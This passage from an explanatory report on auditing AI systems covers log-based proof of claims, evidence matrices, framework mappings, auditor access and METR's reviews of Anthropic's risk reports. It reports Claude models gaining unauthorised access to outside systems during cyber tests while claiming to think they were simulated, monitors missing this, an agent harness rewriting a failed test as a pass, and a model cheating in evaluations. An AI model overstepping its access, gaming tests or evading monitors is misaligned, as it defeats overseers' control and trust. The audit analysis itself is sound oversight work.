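The policy requires a grant from the server, but in State C the agent's own interface wrote the confirmation. A person apparently did click "confirm", and a manager might sincerely describe that as approval. Despite the finding, the person may still have intended to send the email. The finding also assumes that the server's log is complete, because a grant could have existed in a part that the firm lost.

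This is the difficulty in state D. The grant may be missing only from the surviving records, so its absence doesn't prove a violation. Zhao and colleagues would have the auditor leave the email unresolved and report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

In state E, the agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that its log does not cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The valid signatures do not help the auditor tell which explanation is right. If the gateway recorded which program had sent each email, the auditor could probably find out in minutes.

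### Refuting a claim and supporting it

State C alone refutes the claim about March, but even a thousand emails like the one in state B would not establish it. Zhao and colleagues prove that this asymmetry holds, assuming that the audited party may omit actions from its log but does not invent any, and that the independent parties accurately record whatever passes through them.

The proof compares two versions of March. In one, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. In the other, it also sends *c* without a grant and leaves *c* out of its log. The log is identical in both versions, so an auditor who reads only this log must reach the same conclusion in both. Concluding that the claim is true would be wrong in one version, and concluding that it is false would be wrong in the other, so either conclusion risks an error.

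Adding hash chains, signatures or checkpoints to the agent's log would not help, because the log would still be identical in both versions. The gateway's log would differ, because it would contain *c* in only one of them. To support the claim, an auditor therefore needs evidence that would have revealed any violation, such as a record written by someone else at a point that every email must pass through.

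Refuting the claim takes much less evidence. If the records establish that the agent sent a particular email, and a complete log of grants contains no grant for it, the claim is false whatever else happened in March. This holds even if the agent's log is missing half its entries.

The reasoning is sound, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. A gateway is useful only if nothing can bypass it, and an agent with access to a web browser might send a message through someone's private webmail. Independent records can also contain false information. Dai and colleagues built a case in which the software running an agent changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model, so the outside log of messages to the model also contained the false result. The researchers caught the change only because they had also logged the test program's exit code, a number that indicates whether the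 program succeeded.

One might also object that hardly any audit could meet this standard, since auditors routinely accept samples and tolerate small errors. Zhao and colleagues deliberately exclude sampling. A single unreviewed rejection would not disprove a claim that the employer reviewed at least 99 per cent of rejections, and an auditor could support that claim by picking 299 rejections at random and finding that all were reviewed. But the auditor must pick them from a list that includes any unreviewed rejections, and so still needs a record that does not depend on the review log.

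### Matching the recruiters' reviews

The claim about the ranking system is that a recruiter looked at every application below the cut-off before the employer sent a rejection. The employer's email provider serves as the gateway. It logs outgoing messages, and neither the developer nor the recruiters can edit its log.

The auditor tested the written procedure by checking 60 rejections by hand. If two logs share an application number, a program can match the records for every rejection. Suppose one employer sent 6,000 rejection emails between January and June. The recruitment software logged a review before the email for 5,720 of them and after the email for 190. It logged no review for the other 90.

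One confirmed late review is enough to refute the claim, so the auditor should first check that the two systems' times are comparable. If one system failed to switch to summer time, some reviews could appear an hour too early or too late relative to the emails. The auditor can check this with a few emails whose order is known from another source. If 150 of the 190 reviews came more than a day after the email, the claim is false even if the clocks differ by an hour.

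The 90 missing reviews are harder to interpret, for the same reasons as in states D and E. The software may have been down for an afternoon, or a recruiter may have sent the emails directly from a mailbox. The auditor should also match reviews to emails. A review without an email may mean that the recruiter overruled the ranking or that the employer rejected the applicant by telephone, which the email provider could not have logged. To catch telephone rejections, the auditor has to start from the system's list of applicants below the cut-off and find out what happened to each one.

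Even some of the 5,720 reviews that came in time may not count. Suppose 240 of them have the same timestamp, 8:59 on 21 April, because someone selected the whole list and clicked once. The email policy would allow something similar, since one grant can cover several documents for the same recipient. Zhao and colleagues defend such batches, arguing that asking people to approve every action separately may encourage them to click without thinking. The recruiters make a stricter claim, that someone *looked at* each application. If the software also logs when a recruiter opens an application, the auditor can check whether anyone opened those 240.

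The log should also show what the recruiter approved. Suppose an applicant uploads a corrected CV on 13 March, a day after the review, and the employer sends the rejection on 14 March. The review came before the rejection, but nobody reviewed the corrected version. A log entry with the hash of the reviewed application would reveal the mismatch, much as the grant in the email case identifies a particular attachment.

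*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are not enough for work that people and AI systems share, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercises. The ranking system's developer, for example, could log every rank without recording whether a recruiter ever disagreed with one. More detailed logs would only partly solve this. An application that stayed open for three seconds was almost certainly not read, but if it stayed open for five minutes, the recruiter may have been at the screen or away from it.

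### Finding the right entries among 481 million

Even when the software has recorded an event, the auditor still has to find it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) from runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet.

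Anthropic had used an AI agent to choose which transcripts to scan, and the agent missed a set from runs that also had internet access. The company noticed this in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A scan of the missing set revealed another incident, from January 2026. Better logging would not have helped, because the transcript already existed but had been left out of the original scan.

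Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many. A program looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding the known cases again is a sensible check, but four are too few to show much about the search. If it detected only 70 per cent of such incidents, it would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). Anthropic could test the search more rigorously by hiding a few hundred invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds. An auditor can do the same on a smaller scale by asking the employer to insert some unreviewed rejections into a copy of the recruiters' log.

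The incidents also show how to read an agent's written reasoning, which the Singapore Consensus recommends that developers log. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and in July Anthropic reported that they appeared to have believed it. Anthropic later withdrew that assessment, saying it should not have relied solely on what Claude said it believed. When researchers edited one model's transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, its behaviour hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Some of Anthropic's newer monitors, which read this reasoning, would have missed the same incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that no real harm was occurring. A log of reasoning proves that the model produced those words, but the model's actions are usually better evidence, provided that someone else recorded them.

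### How much should a log contain?

Answering every question about the ranking system would require a log of each complete application, its rank and everything the recruiter did with it. That log would also be a second copy of thousands of people's career histories, possibly including illnesses and criminal records, and an attractive target for thieves. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes this as a balance between completeness and minimisation, which means collecting no more personal data than necessary. It suggests encrypting sensitive fields, restricting access to particular purposes and limiting how long companies keep the data. It also acknowledges that the details need more work where several organisations have to piece together what happened.

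A complete log must record every event but not every detail of it, which reduces the conflict. To show that a review preceded every rejection, the log needs an entry for each application but not the applicant's name or CV. An application number, a hash of the application, the recruiter's account and the times of the review and rejection would be enough. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the independent record contain only the fields needed to decide the claim. For instance, the email provider's log does not need the message text if the employer puts the application number in a separate field.

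A hash alone does not make personal data anonymous. Someone who wants to know whether a particular person applied can hash a likely name and date of birth and look for the result in the log. The developer should therefore combine the data with a secret random value before hashing. Encryption is more flexible. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of entries by default and lets the operator disclose them one at a time, so an auditor could ask for the contents of 60 entries and verify the chain for the other 5,940 without reading them.

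Recruiters have a claim to privacy too. A log of how long each one spends on an application helps the auditor find careless reviews, but it also lets a manager rank recruiters by speed, which would probably make the reviews worse. The employer could let only auditors see these times and delete them earlier than the rest of the log data.

Deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the links after it. A common solution is to store the job application separately and put only its hash, calculated with a secret value, in the chain. The employer can then delete the application and the secret value when data protection law requires it, without breaking the chain. The auditor can still establish that a review came before the rejection, but nobody can check any longer whether the recruiter should have overruled the ranking.

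## How can one document serve several criteria?

An auditor can use the ranking system's datasheet to assess transparency, reliability and fairness, but the auditor needed logs from two organisations to test one claim about human review. Evidence and criteria therefore have a many-to-many relationship. A document contains several facts, each fact can be relevant to several indicators, and assessing most indicators requires facts from more than one document.

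Using one datasheet as evidence for three criteria saves work, because the developer writes one document instead of three and the auditor verifies it only once. But a mistake in the datasheet can undermine several conclusions.

### Cross-references in VDE SPEC 90012

The German specification by Hauschke and Hildebrandt explicitly allows the same indicator to count towards different criteria. Each indicator's code begins with the initial of its value, so T1.2 belongs to transparency, R1.2 to reliability and F1.7 to fairness.

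T1.2 concerns whether the developer has analysed and documented the characteristics of its datasets, including how well they fit the system's field of use and their potential for bias. A note beside it refers to R1.2, on whether the data suits the intended purpose, and to F1.7. Suppose the ranking system's developer counted its training applications by type of job and found very few for nursing. The count helps with T1.2 whatever the result, because the developer made and recorded it. Under R1.2, the small number of nursing applications counts against the system if a hospital wants to use it.

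Indicator A2.1 concerns whether people can give feedback and get information about the system through a defined channel. The channel should cover the subjects of eight other indicators, spread over four values, including the intended use, the possible harms and the explanations for affected people. The auditor can reuse the evidence collected for those eight indicators, but also has to check that whoever answers a rejected applicant's questions has access to it.

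The specification mentions datasheets under the indicators for the origin of the data, the analysis of bias, and the working conditions of outside data labelers. One datasheet can earn very different grades on different indicators. A detailed one can get an A for the data's origin. But A1.1 concerns logs of how the developer collected and processed the data, and a developer that has documented the origin but has no logs gets a D. The best grades for bias analysis require a datasheet that names the sources the developer examined and the methods it used. The ranking system's datasheet describes no such analysis, so it can't support a good grade for bias analysis.

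Some indicators also depend on each other. The developer has to base its definition of fairness on its list of target groups and marginalised groups, its fairness metrics on that definition, and its bias analysis on both the definition and the metrics. If the list omits people with gaps in employment, the developer will probably overlook them in the later steps too. An auditor could easily mistake the four consistent documents for independent confirmations.

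Grades can also pass from one part of a system to the whole. If a system uses several datasets, the lowest grade among them applies to the system. A company that builds a supplier's component into its product may reuse the supplier's grades for that component without a further check. Suppose the ranking system's developer buys a program that turns scanned CVs into text. The developer can easily reuse the supplier's grade for documenting the origin of its data, because the origin is the same whoever uses the program. It is harder to reuse a grade for whether the data suits the intended purpose, since the supplier may have trained the program on English CVs while the employers receive German ones. The specification limits such reuse to indicators that can be meaningfully assigned to a component, and the auditor should ask how the developer identified them.

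### An evidence matrix

An auditor can track these links in an evidence matrix, a table that shows which observables each item of evidence supports. The matrix below covers six items and six observables for the ranking system. Each entry names the relevant passage, then what that passage does not establish.

| Item | Data origin documented (transparency) | Training data suits the intended use (reliability) | At least 84 per cent agreement with employers (reliability) | Shortlisting gap of at most five points (fairness) | Review before every rejection (human oversight) | Developer acts on known problems (accountability) |
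|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet, version 5 | Origin: 12 employers, 2019 to 2024. Open: whether they confirm it | Known limits: few nursing applications. Open: coverage of other jobs | – | Cleaning: names deleted. Open: whether other fields reveal the group | – | Known limits: a recorded weakness. Open: any action on it |
| Data-preparation script | Steps that delete records. Open: who supplied the records | Rule on employment gaps, which removes 29,000 applications. Open: how the system ranks such people | Same rule, applied to the test data. Open: accuracy for people with long gaps | Same rule, applied to the test data. Open: the shortlisting gap among all applicants | – | – |
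| Test report | – | – | 3,440 of 4,000 agree. Open: whether employers decided well | 26 against 30 per cent. Open: the gap among future applicants | – | – |
| February minutes | – | – | – | Entry on a gap of seven points. Open: which test produced it | – | No later entry on the gap. Open: action that nobody minuted |
| Recruiters' review log | – | – | – | – | Time of each review. Open: rejections without an entry | – |
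| Email provider's log | – | – | – | – | Time of each rejection email. Open: rejections by telephone | – |

The datasheet's four entries differ greatly in strength. The entry on the data's origin is the strongest, because the observable is about documentation and the datasheet is that documentation. On reliability, the remark about nursing is credible but covers only one type of job. The entry on fairness is weak. The developer deleted names in the hope of treating groups equally, but the observable concerns the resulting shortlisting rates, and the datasheet contains none. If the developer had written "see datasheet" in all four cells, a reader could not have seen these differences.

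One criterion may need several documents. In the column on human review, for example, it takes both logs to establish the order of events for every rejection sent by email.

Adding documents does not always strengthen a claim. The fairness column has four entries, more than any other, but the test report and the minutes differ on the size of the gap. Fairness is probably the most doubtful claim, yet an auditor who counted entries would rate it as the best supported.

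### Reuse across frameworks

A developer may have to satisfy several frameworks, each with its own criteria. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes companies that run separate projects for the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), voluntary guidance published in 2023. These companies end up with several inventories of their AI systems and several risk registers. Dhiman proposes a single body of evidence for all three frameworks, but no field study has tested the proposal yet.

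To reuse evidence this way, a company needs to know which requirements correspond. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists published mappings between the AI RMF and other texts, including one to ISO/IEC 42001 that Microsoft wrote and NIST hosts. That mapping is also many-to-many. One AI RMF item, on documenting test design and data selection, corresponds to eight ISO items, and the ISO item on technical documentation corresponds to at least ten AI RMF items.

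A mapping can also connect parts of a single process to different criteria. NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* (2025) covers a standard on assessing an AI system's impact on people. It links the standard's guidance on recording and reporting to the AI RMF's requirements for policies, and the standard's guidance on approval to the requirements for accountability. Different passages of one impact assessment could therefore support both sets of requirements.

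When NIST lists a mapping, that does not mean it endorses the other text or considers either text to cover the other fully. For example, Microsoft's mapping links the AI RMF item on fairness and bias only to ISO items about assessing impacts on individuals, groups and society. It would not direct an auditor to the ISO items on data quality or testing, even though the best evidence about the ranking system's fairness is in its data and test results.

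Mappings can also contradict each other. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) matches the AI Act's logging rule to ISO item 6.2.4, which it labels "activity records". In Microsoft's mapping, item 6.2.4 is verification and validation, and event logs come under 6.2.8. An auditor who followed the wrong mapping would look for logs among the test reports. It is safer to use a mapping to find the requirement, then read the requirement itself.

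Even a correct mapping can mislead, because the frameworks govern different things. Dhiman points out that the AI Act regulates a system according to its intended purpose, ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation's management, and the AI RMF covers how people manage risk over a system's life. For example, the ranking system's risk register could satisfy an ISO auditor but not an authority enforcing the AI Act. The auditor might want to see that staff review it every quarter, while the authority would want to know which risks it lists for version 3.2.

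The EU's harmonised standards should make part of this easier. The European Commission says that once the Official Journal cites such a standard, an annex will show which legal requirements its clauses cover. Existing international standards are not a full substitute. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), found that the international standards then under consideration only partially covered the Act's requirements.

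Article 11(2) of the AI Act requires a single set of technical documentation for a high-risk system related to a product covered by the EU laws listed in Section A of Annex I. The documentation must contain all the information that the AI Act and those laws require. The ranking system falls under Annex III, so this requirement does not apply to it.

### Deciding when one document is enough

*UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026), a framework for AI in road transport, has the most detailed method for combining requirements. It splits ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act and the AI RMF into 154 requirements and compares them in pairs. It groups two requirements if they demand the same action on the same object, such as a dataset or a risk register. It separately tests whether one document, produced once, would satisfy an assessor who asked about either requirement. Finally, it checks whether meeting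 one requirement always means meeting the other, in which case the stricter one sets the standard.

Butt and colleagues begin their worked example with twelve requirements about data: four from ISO, five from the AI Act and three from the AI RMF. Checking whether data is complete and representative differs from examining it for unfair bias, so they created one control for data quality and another for bias. A single data quality report supports both controls. They kept separate the AI Act's permission to process sensitive data to detect bias, because neither of the other frameworks contains anything comparable.

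The ranking system's auditor could apply the test about documents on a smaller scale, by checking whether the datasheet alone would satisfy someone with a single question. It might satisfy someone who asked only where the applications came from, once a few employers had confirmed the entry, but it would not be enough for someone who asked whether the system treats the minority group fairly, however well the developer had written it.

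In computer security, one check can already produce separate results for several standards. *AspisAI* (2026) describes software that evaluated a company's access controls against three security standards at once. It recorded a result for each standard with the clause number, so that each assessor could find the relevant one. The controls covered only 85 per cent of the systems because one database was still waiting for an upgrade. The output identified this gap instead of just reporting a failure, so an engineer could see what to fix.

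### How much work does reuse save?

Butt and colleagues estimate that a company handling the three frameworks separately would need 37 documents, and that 20 shared documents could replace them, a reduction of 46 per cent. Sixteen of the 20 serve all three frameworks. Across four invented road systems, the reduction ranged from 25 to 50 per cent. It was smallest for a rural junction with two AI components, where 12 documents replaced 16. A small developer might therefore see a reduction of less than 46 per cent.

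These figures count documents, not hours of work. Combining three reports into one saves little work if the new report is three times as long. The percentage saved also depends on the team's own list of separate documents. Starting from 33 documents would reduce the saving to 39 per cent, and starting from 41 would raise it to 51 per cent. No company supplied data for the four systems, and no outside practitioner has yet assessed the mappings.

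The team's software followed every link between requirements, controls and documents and found none broken, which shows only that each link leads to an entry in the team's own catalogue. The catalogue cites ISO controls numbered up to A.18, but the corresponding numbers in Microsoft's mapping stop at 10, so several links seem to lead to controls that the standard does not contain. The software could not detect this, but a person could check it against the standard in minutes.

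Cilla Ugarte and colleagues cite savings of 40 to 70 per cent in compliance costs from regulatory technology. That figure does not isolate the effect of reusing documents, and it comes from outside AI governance. Reuse probably avoids a good deal of duplicate paperwork, but how much time it saves in an AI audit is still unknown.

### One error, several wrong conclusions

Suppose the auditor's conclusions on two criteria rest on the datasheet alone, and the datasheet has a 5 per cent chance of containing a serious error. A serious error makes both conclusions wrong, so the chance that both are wrong is 5 per cent. If each conclusion rested on its own document, and each document had an independent 5 per cent chance of containing a serious error, the chance that both were wrong would be 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25 per cent.

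| Outcome | One shared document | Two independent documents |
|---|---|---|
| Both conclusions wrong | 5% | 0.25% |
| Exactly one wrong | 0% | 9.5% |
| Neither wrong | 95% | 90.25% |

Sharing a document leaves the expected number of wrong conclusions at 0.1, as both columns show, and raises the chance that all the conclusions are right, but it also makes the failures coincide. A reader who sees good results on transparency, reliability and fairness will naturally think the system is unlikely to be seriously flawed. If all three results come from one datasheet, the reader has much less reason for confidence than it appears.

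The datasheet leaves out the rule about employment gaps, which affects the evidence on transparency, reliability and fairness. Its account of how the developer handled the data is incomplete. The training data also matches real applicants less closely than the datasheet suggests, and the developer removed a larger share of women's applications than of men's.

Using a second document for the same criterion helps only if its errors are independent of the first document's. If the second document repeats half of the first one's serious errors, both contain the same error 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5 per cent of the time, ten times as often as with independent documents. Whoever writes a technical file will probably copy the description of the data from the datasheet, so any mistake in the datasheet about the cleaning steps will appear in both. The script exposed the omission because it determined what happened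 to the data, whatever anyone wrote afterwards.

Reused supplier grades can spread an error much further. If 50 companies build the same CV reader into their products and accept the supplier's grades without checking them, one mistake in those grades can end up in 50 assessments.

### Stretched documents and stale links

Developers may submit a document as evidence for a criterion it was not written to address. For example, a data protection impact assessment might examine in detail whether applicants' personal information could leak. A developer might also submit it as evidence that the system does not discriminate. The title "impact assessment" makes this look plausible, but the assessors may never have compared shortlisting rates between groups. An auditor should ask what question the author was trying to answer and which passage is relevant to the new question.

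Links also go out of date. Suppose the developer removes the rule about employment gaps, retrains the model and releases version 3.3 with version 6 of the datasheet. If the matrix links to "the datasheet" without a version number, its old conclusions now appear to rest on a passage the auditor has never read. If it links to version 5, the passage is still there but describes data that was not used to train the current model. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues observe that evidence is often six months old by the time an auditor asks for it.

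VDE SPEC 90012 seems to contain outdated cross-references. The list under A2.1, the feedback channel, labels F1.7 "Bias", but F1.7 is about trade-offs between fairness and other aims, and the indicator on bias is F1.6. T1.2, which covers the potential for bias, also refers to F1.7. Someone probably renumbered the indicators without updating the references. A reader who followed the reference from T1.2 might not notice the error, because F1.7 also asks a sensible question about fairness.

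### Precise links and second sources

An auditor can prevent most of these problems by recording more than a file name in each cell of the matrix. A useful link contains the passage, the document's version and fingerprint, the version of the system it describes, and the date someone last checked it. When the developer releases version 3.3, the auditor can find the four cells that depend on the datasheet and reread the passages they cite. The old links should stay in place, because the conclusions about version 3.2 still depend on version 5 of the datasheet.

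Software can do part of this. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues adapted OSCAL, a format that NIST developed for security controls, so that one file can refer to requirements in all three AI frameworks. Each test links to the risk it addresses, the planned remedy and the company's policy. The team tried the format on a credit-scoring model. A check of how the training data treated different age groups gave a ratio of 0.286, below the required 0.50, so the software opened a task for the developers to fix it. The software also stores fingerprints of the data and the model's weights.

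Links need to be checked after every change. *Agile V* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) describes a small project of about 500 lines of code in which AI agents wrote the software, its tests and a matrix linking requirements to tests. In the second round of work, one requirement was added and four of the original seven changed. A separate checking agent then found ten problems, including outdated references to a programming interface. Koch and Wellbrock now mark each test result with the round it belongs to. They evaluated their own method on a single project, so the case doesn't show how often such errors occur.

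Software can detect that the datasheet has changed, but someone still has to judge whether the new passage supports the old conclusion. The matrix helps the auditor decide where to spend review time. In the example, the datasheet and the script each support four observables, so an hour checking either one benefits more conclusions than an hour checking the minutes.

The auditor should also look for a second source wherever a wrong conclusion would do serious harm. Confirmation from two or three of the 12 employers is probably enough to verify the data's origin. To assess fairness, the auditor needs evidence that does not depend on the developer's data preparation, such as a test on new applications, including some from people with long gaps in employment.

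## How much depends on who supplies the evidence and what the auditor may see?

An employer that confirms where its applications went is a better source on that point than the developer, because the employer gains nothing from making the datasheet look good. Financial auditors have formalised this kind of judgement in a ranking of sources, but the ranking was designed for invoices and bank balances, and parts of it are less reliable for AI.

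### The accountants' ranking

ISA 500, the standard that defines sufficiency and appropriateness, sets out the ranking as a series of comparisons and allows for exceptions to each.

| Usually more reliable | Usually less reliable | Where AI evidence strains the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A source outside the company | A source inside it | An employer can confirm which applications it sent, but not which ones the developer used in training |
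| What the auditor observes directly | What someone reports or the auditor infers | The developer may be running the system that the auditor observes, and a language model may behave differently in a test |
| Written evidence | Oral evidence | AI tools can write a convincing procedure in minutes, while a recruiter's unguarded remark may be closer to the truth |
| Originals | Copies | A copied file can be identical to the original, so the harder question is whether employers use that file |
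| Internal records under good controls | Internal records under weak controls | The same engineers may control the record and the software that writes it |

The first comparison causes the most trouble. To check a bank balance, an accountant writes to the bank, which keeps its own record of the same money. Usually only the ranking system's developer keeps a record of how it trained version 3.2. The auditor therefore has to use the developer's own evidence for much of the work and find ways to test it, so the result depends heavily on what the developer lets the auditor see.

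The comparisons can also conflict, as when an auditor has to weigh a signed letter from the developer's chief executive, which is written but internal, against an outside recruiter's oral comment. ISA 500 has no formula for such cases, though it warns that an outside source may be unreliable if it doesn't know the subject. The auditor should ask whether the executive or the recruiter was in a position to know, and what each would lose by being wrong.

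### From sending queries to interviewing staff

A few years ago, the debate over access focused mostly on the model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss serious faults. An auditor could submit thousands of altered applications to the ranking system without finding the phrase that lifts an applicant 50 places. With access to the parameters, the auditor can calculate how the score responds to each part of an application and use the results to guide the search. An auditor who can briefly retrain a language model may also find abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal.

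Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see code, documentation and internal test results. For developers who feared theft, they proposed letting auditors run their analyses on the developer's computers without taking a copy of the parameters.

Brundage and colleagues extend the list to the whole company. Auditors would have access to model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff, in proportion to the audit's scope. Records of computing power, for example, could reveal a large undocumented training run. For the most sensitive material, they suggest that only part of the audit team sees it, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or that an AI system summarises it for the auditors. If an AI system is used, the auditors also have to find out who controls it.

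The paper grades audits by how much the auditors have to take on trust, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditors can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Draw conclusions mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of existing practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
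| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and examine more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out material deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A dishonest company could therefore deceive a competent auditor at any level achievable today. Stating this in audit reports would be useful because readers tend to assume that an auditor would have noticed any deception.

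### What EU authorities can demand

A private auditor sees what the contract allows. The AI Act lets some bodies demand evidence, but they must request it in a certain order.

Annex VII of the EU AI Act governs assessments by notified bodies, the organisations that check certain high-risk systems before sale. The notified body starts with the technical documentation. Where relevant and necessary, it also gets full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely if need be. It can require more evidence or further tests, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. It can ask for the trained model and its parameters only if all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and it must give reasons.

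A notified body would not normally see the ranking system's file, because Article 43 lets providers of employment systems assess their own conformity. Under Article 74, the market surveillance authorities that police systems on sale can also demand the documentation and the datasets. They can obtain source code only with a reasoned request, and only if two conditions hold: they need the code to assess conformity, and checks based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. They must keep what they learn confidential.

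This order protects trade secrets, but it isn't based on how useful the evidence is. The rule that dropped people with gaps in employment was in a short script that an auditor could read in minutes, but an authority would have to work through the documents and data first. The authority might still reach the script quickly. If the datasheet lists 200,000 applications and the training log shows 171,000, the documents can't explain the difference, so the authority has a good reason to ask for the script.

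Article 92 lets the European Commission itself evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them, including to source code. The high-risk duties that Article 74 would help enforce do not apply to the ranking system until December 2027, and until then what outsiders can see depends mostly on contracts and voluntary cooperation.

### METR's first reviews of Anthropic

The evaluation organisation METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models, and it describes in unusual detail what evidence it received. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low, but not negligible, risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. METR agreed that the risk was low in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

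METR drew on existing internal documents, written answers and interviews. The documents included the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and sample data from earlier tests. Existing documents have an advantage over answers to an auditor's questions because nobody wrote them with that auditor in mind.

METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of assumptions that METR expected its conclusion to rest on. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model in training for written reasoning about deception or other misbehaviour. A model penalised for such reasoning might learn to leave it out, so a reviewer would learn little from finding none. Anthropic first answered in writing that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. That answer may well have been honest, but when METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure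 might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

To check the other answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and also let METR contact other staff privately. By publication METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from Anthropic's. The method is sound, but one interview can't establish much. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into the newer model.

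METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, relied more on correspondence. METR raised more than two dozen points, and some of the answers changed its assessment. For instance, Anthropic had scanned the model's training tasks for any that might reward seeking power. METR at first considered it a significant problem that the report gave too little information about this scan, but downgraded the problem to minor after Anthropic shared more results. Anthropic also disclosed that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks, and that staff had looked over those and found nothing more worrying than in the rest.

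Anthropic also told METR privately that a test of the model's ability to complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological faults, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors. The risk report left out this answer, so its readers could not adjust their views in either respect.

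The same review shows why an auditor should ask for people's first answers. According to the risk report, none of 16 surveyed employees believed that the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But the model's system card shows that three of the 16 had originally thought this likely and two had thought it already possible, and that all five changed their answers after someone followed up with them. METR suspected that the follow-up might have pressured them but could not tell how much.

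Some of METR's evidence came from outside the correspondence. In its own tests, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, but it had used different equipment and different checks for cheating on the two models. Opus 4.6 had also been in public use for weeks without a major incident, and METR wrote that it would otherwise have been less confident in its conclusion.

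A reviewer can agree that a risk is low and still find that the company has not shown it to be low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low.

### Withheld examples and redacted evidence

Anthropic's next report, the August *Risk Report* (2026), included a section in which Claude reviewed the assessment of misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developers did not intend. The report assessed Anthropic's Claude models, so Claude was about as internal as a source can be. METR's review of the same material, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is better evidence, but the reviewers worked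 only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk of catastrophic harm as of July. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. A conclusion based on limited capabilities may not hold for the next model, regardless of the safeguards.

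The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding the examples, but someone who read only the public version, however carefully, would probably have overrated the monitoring.

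By then METR was already doing a much deeper assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. This assessment looks closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1.

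METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate depended a good deal on the source. METR calculated a rate 1.9 times the earlier one using Anthropic's own index of model capability, but 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

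METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which used the same access, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it said those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public could not see it. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the August report. The public version said that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said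 Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. Both statements can be true, but they give rather different impressions.

In March, METR reported that redacted information had no large influence on its conclusions. By November, METR had much better access, but readers had to trust its account for much more of the evidence.

### Selective disclosure

A developer discloses selectively when it hands over true evidence that helps its case and withholds true evidence that doesn't. The auditor can verify every item it receives and still reach the wrong conclusion.

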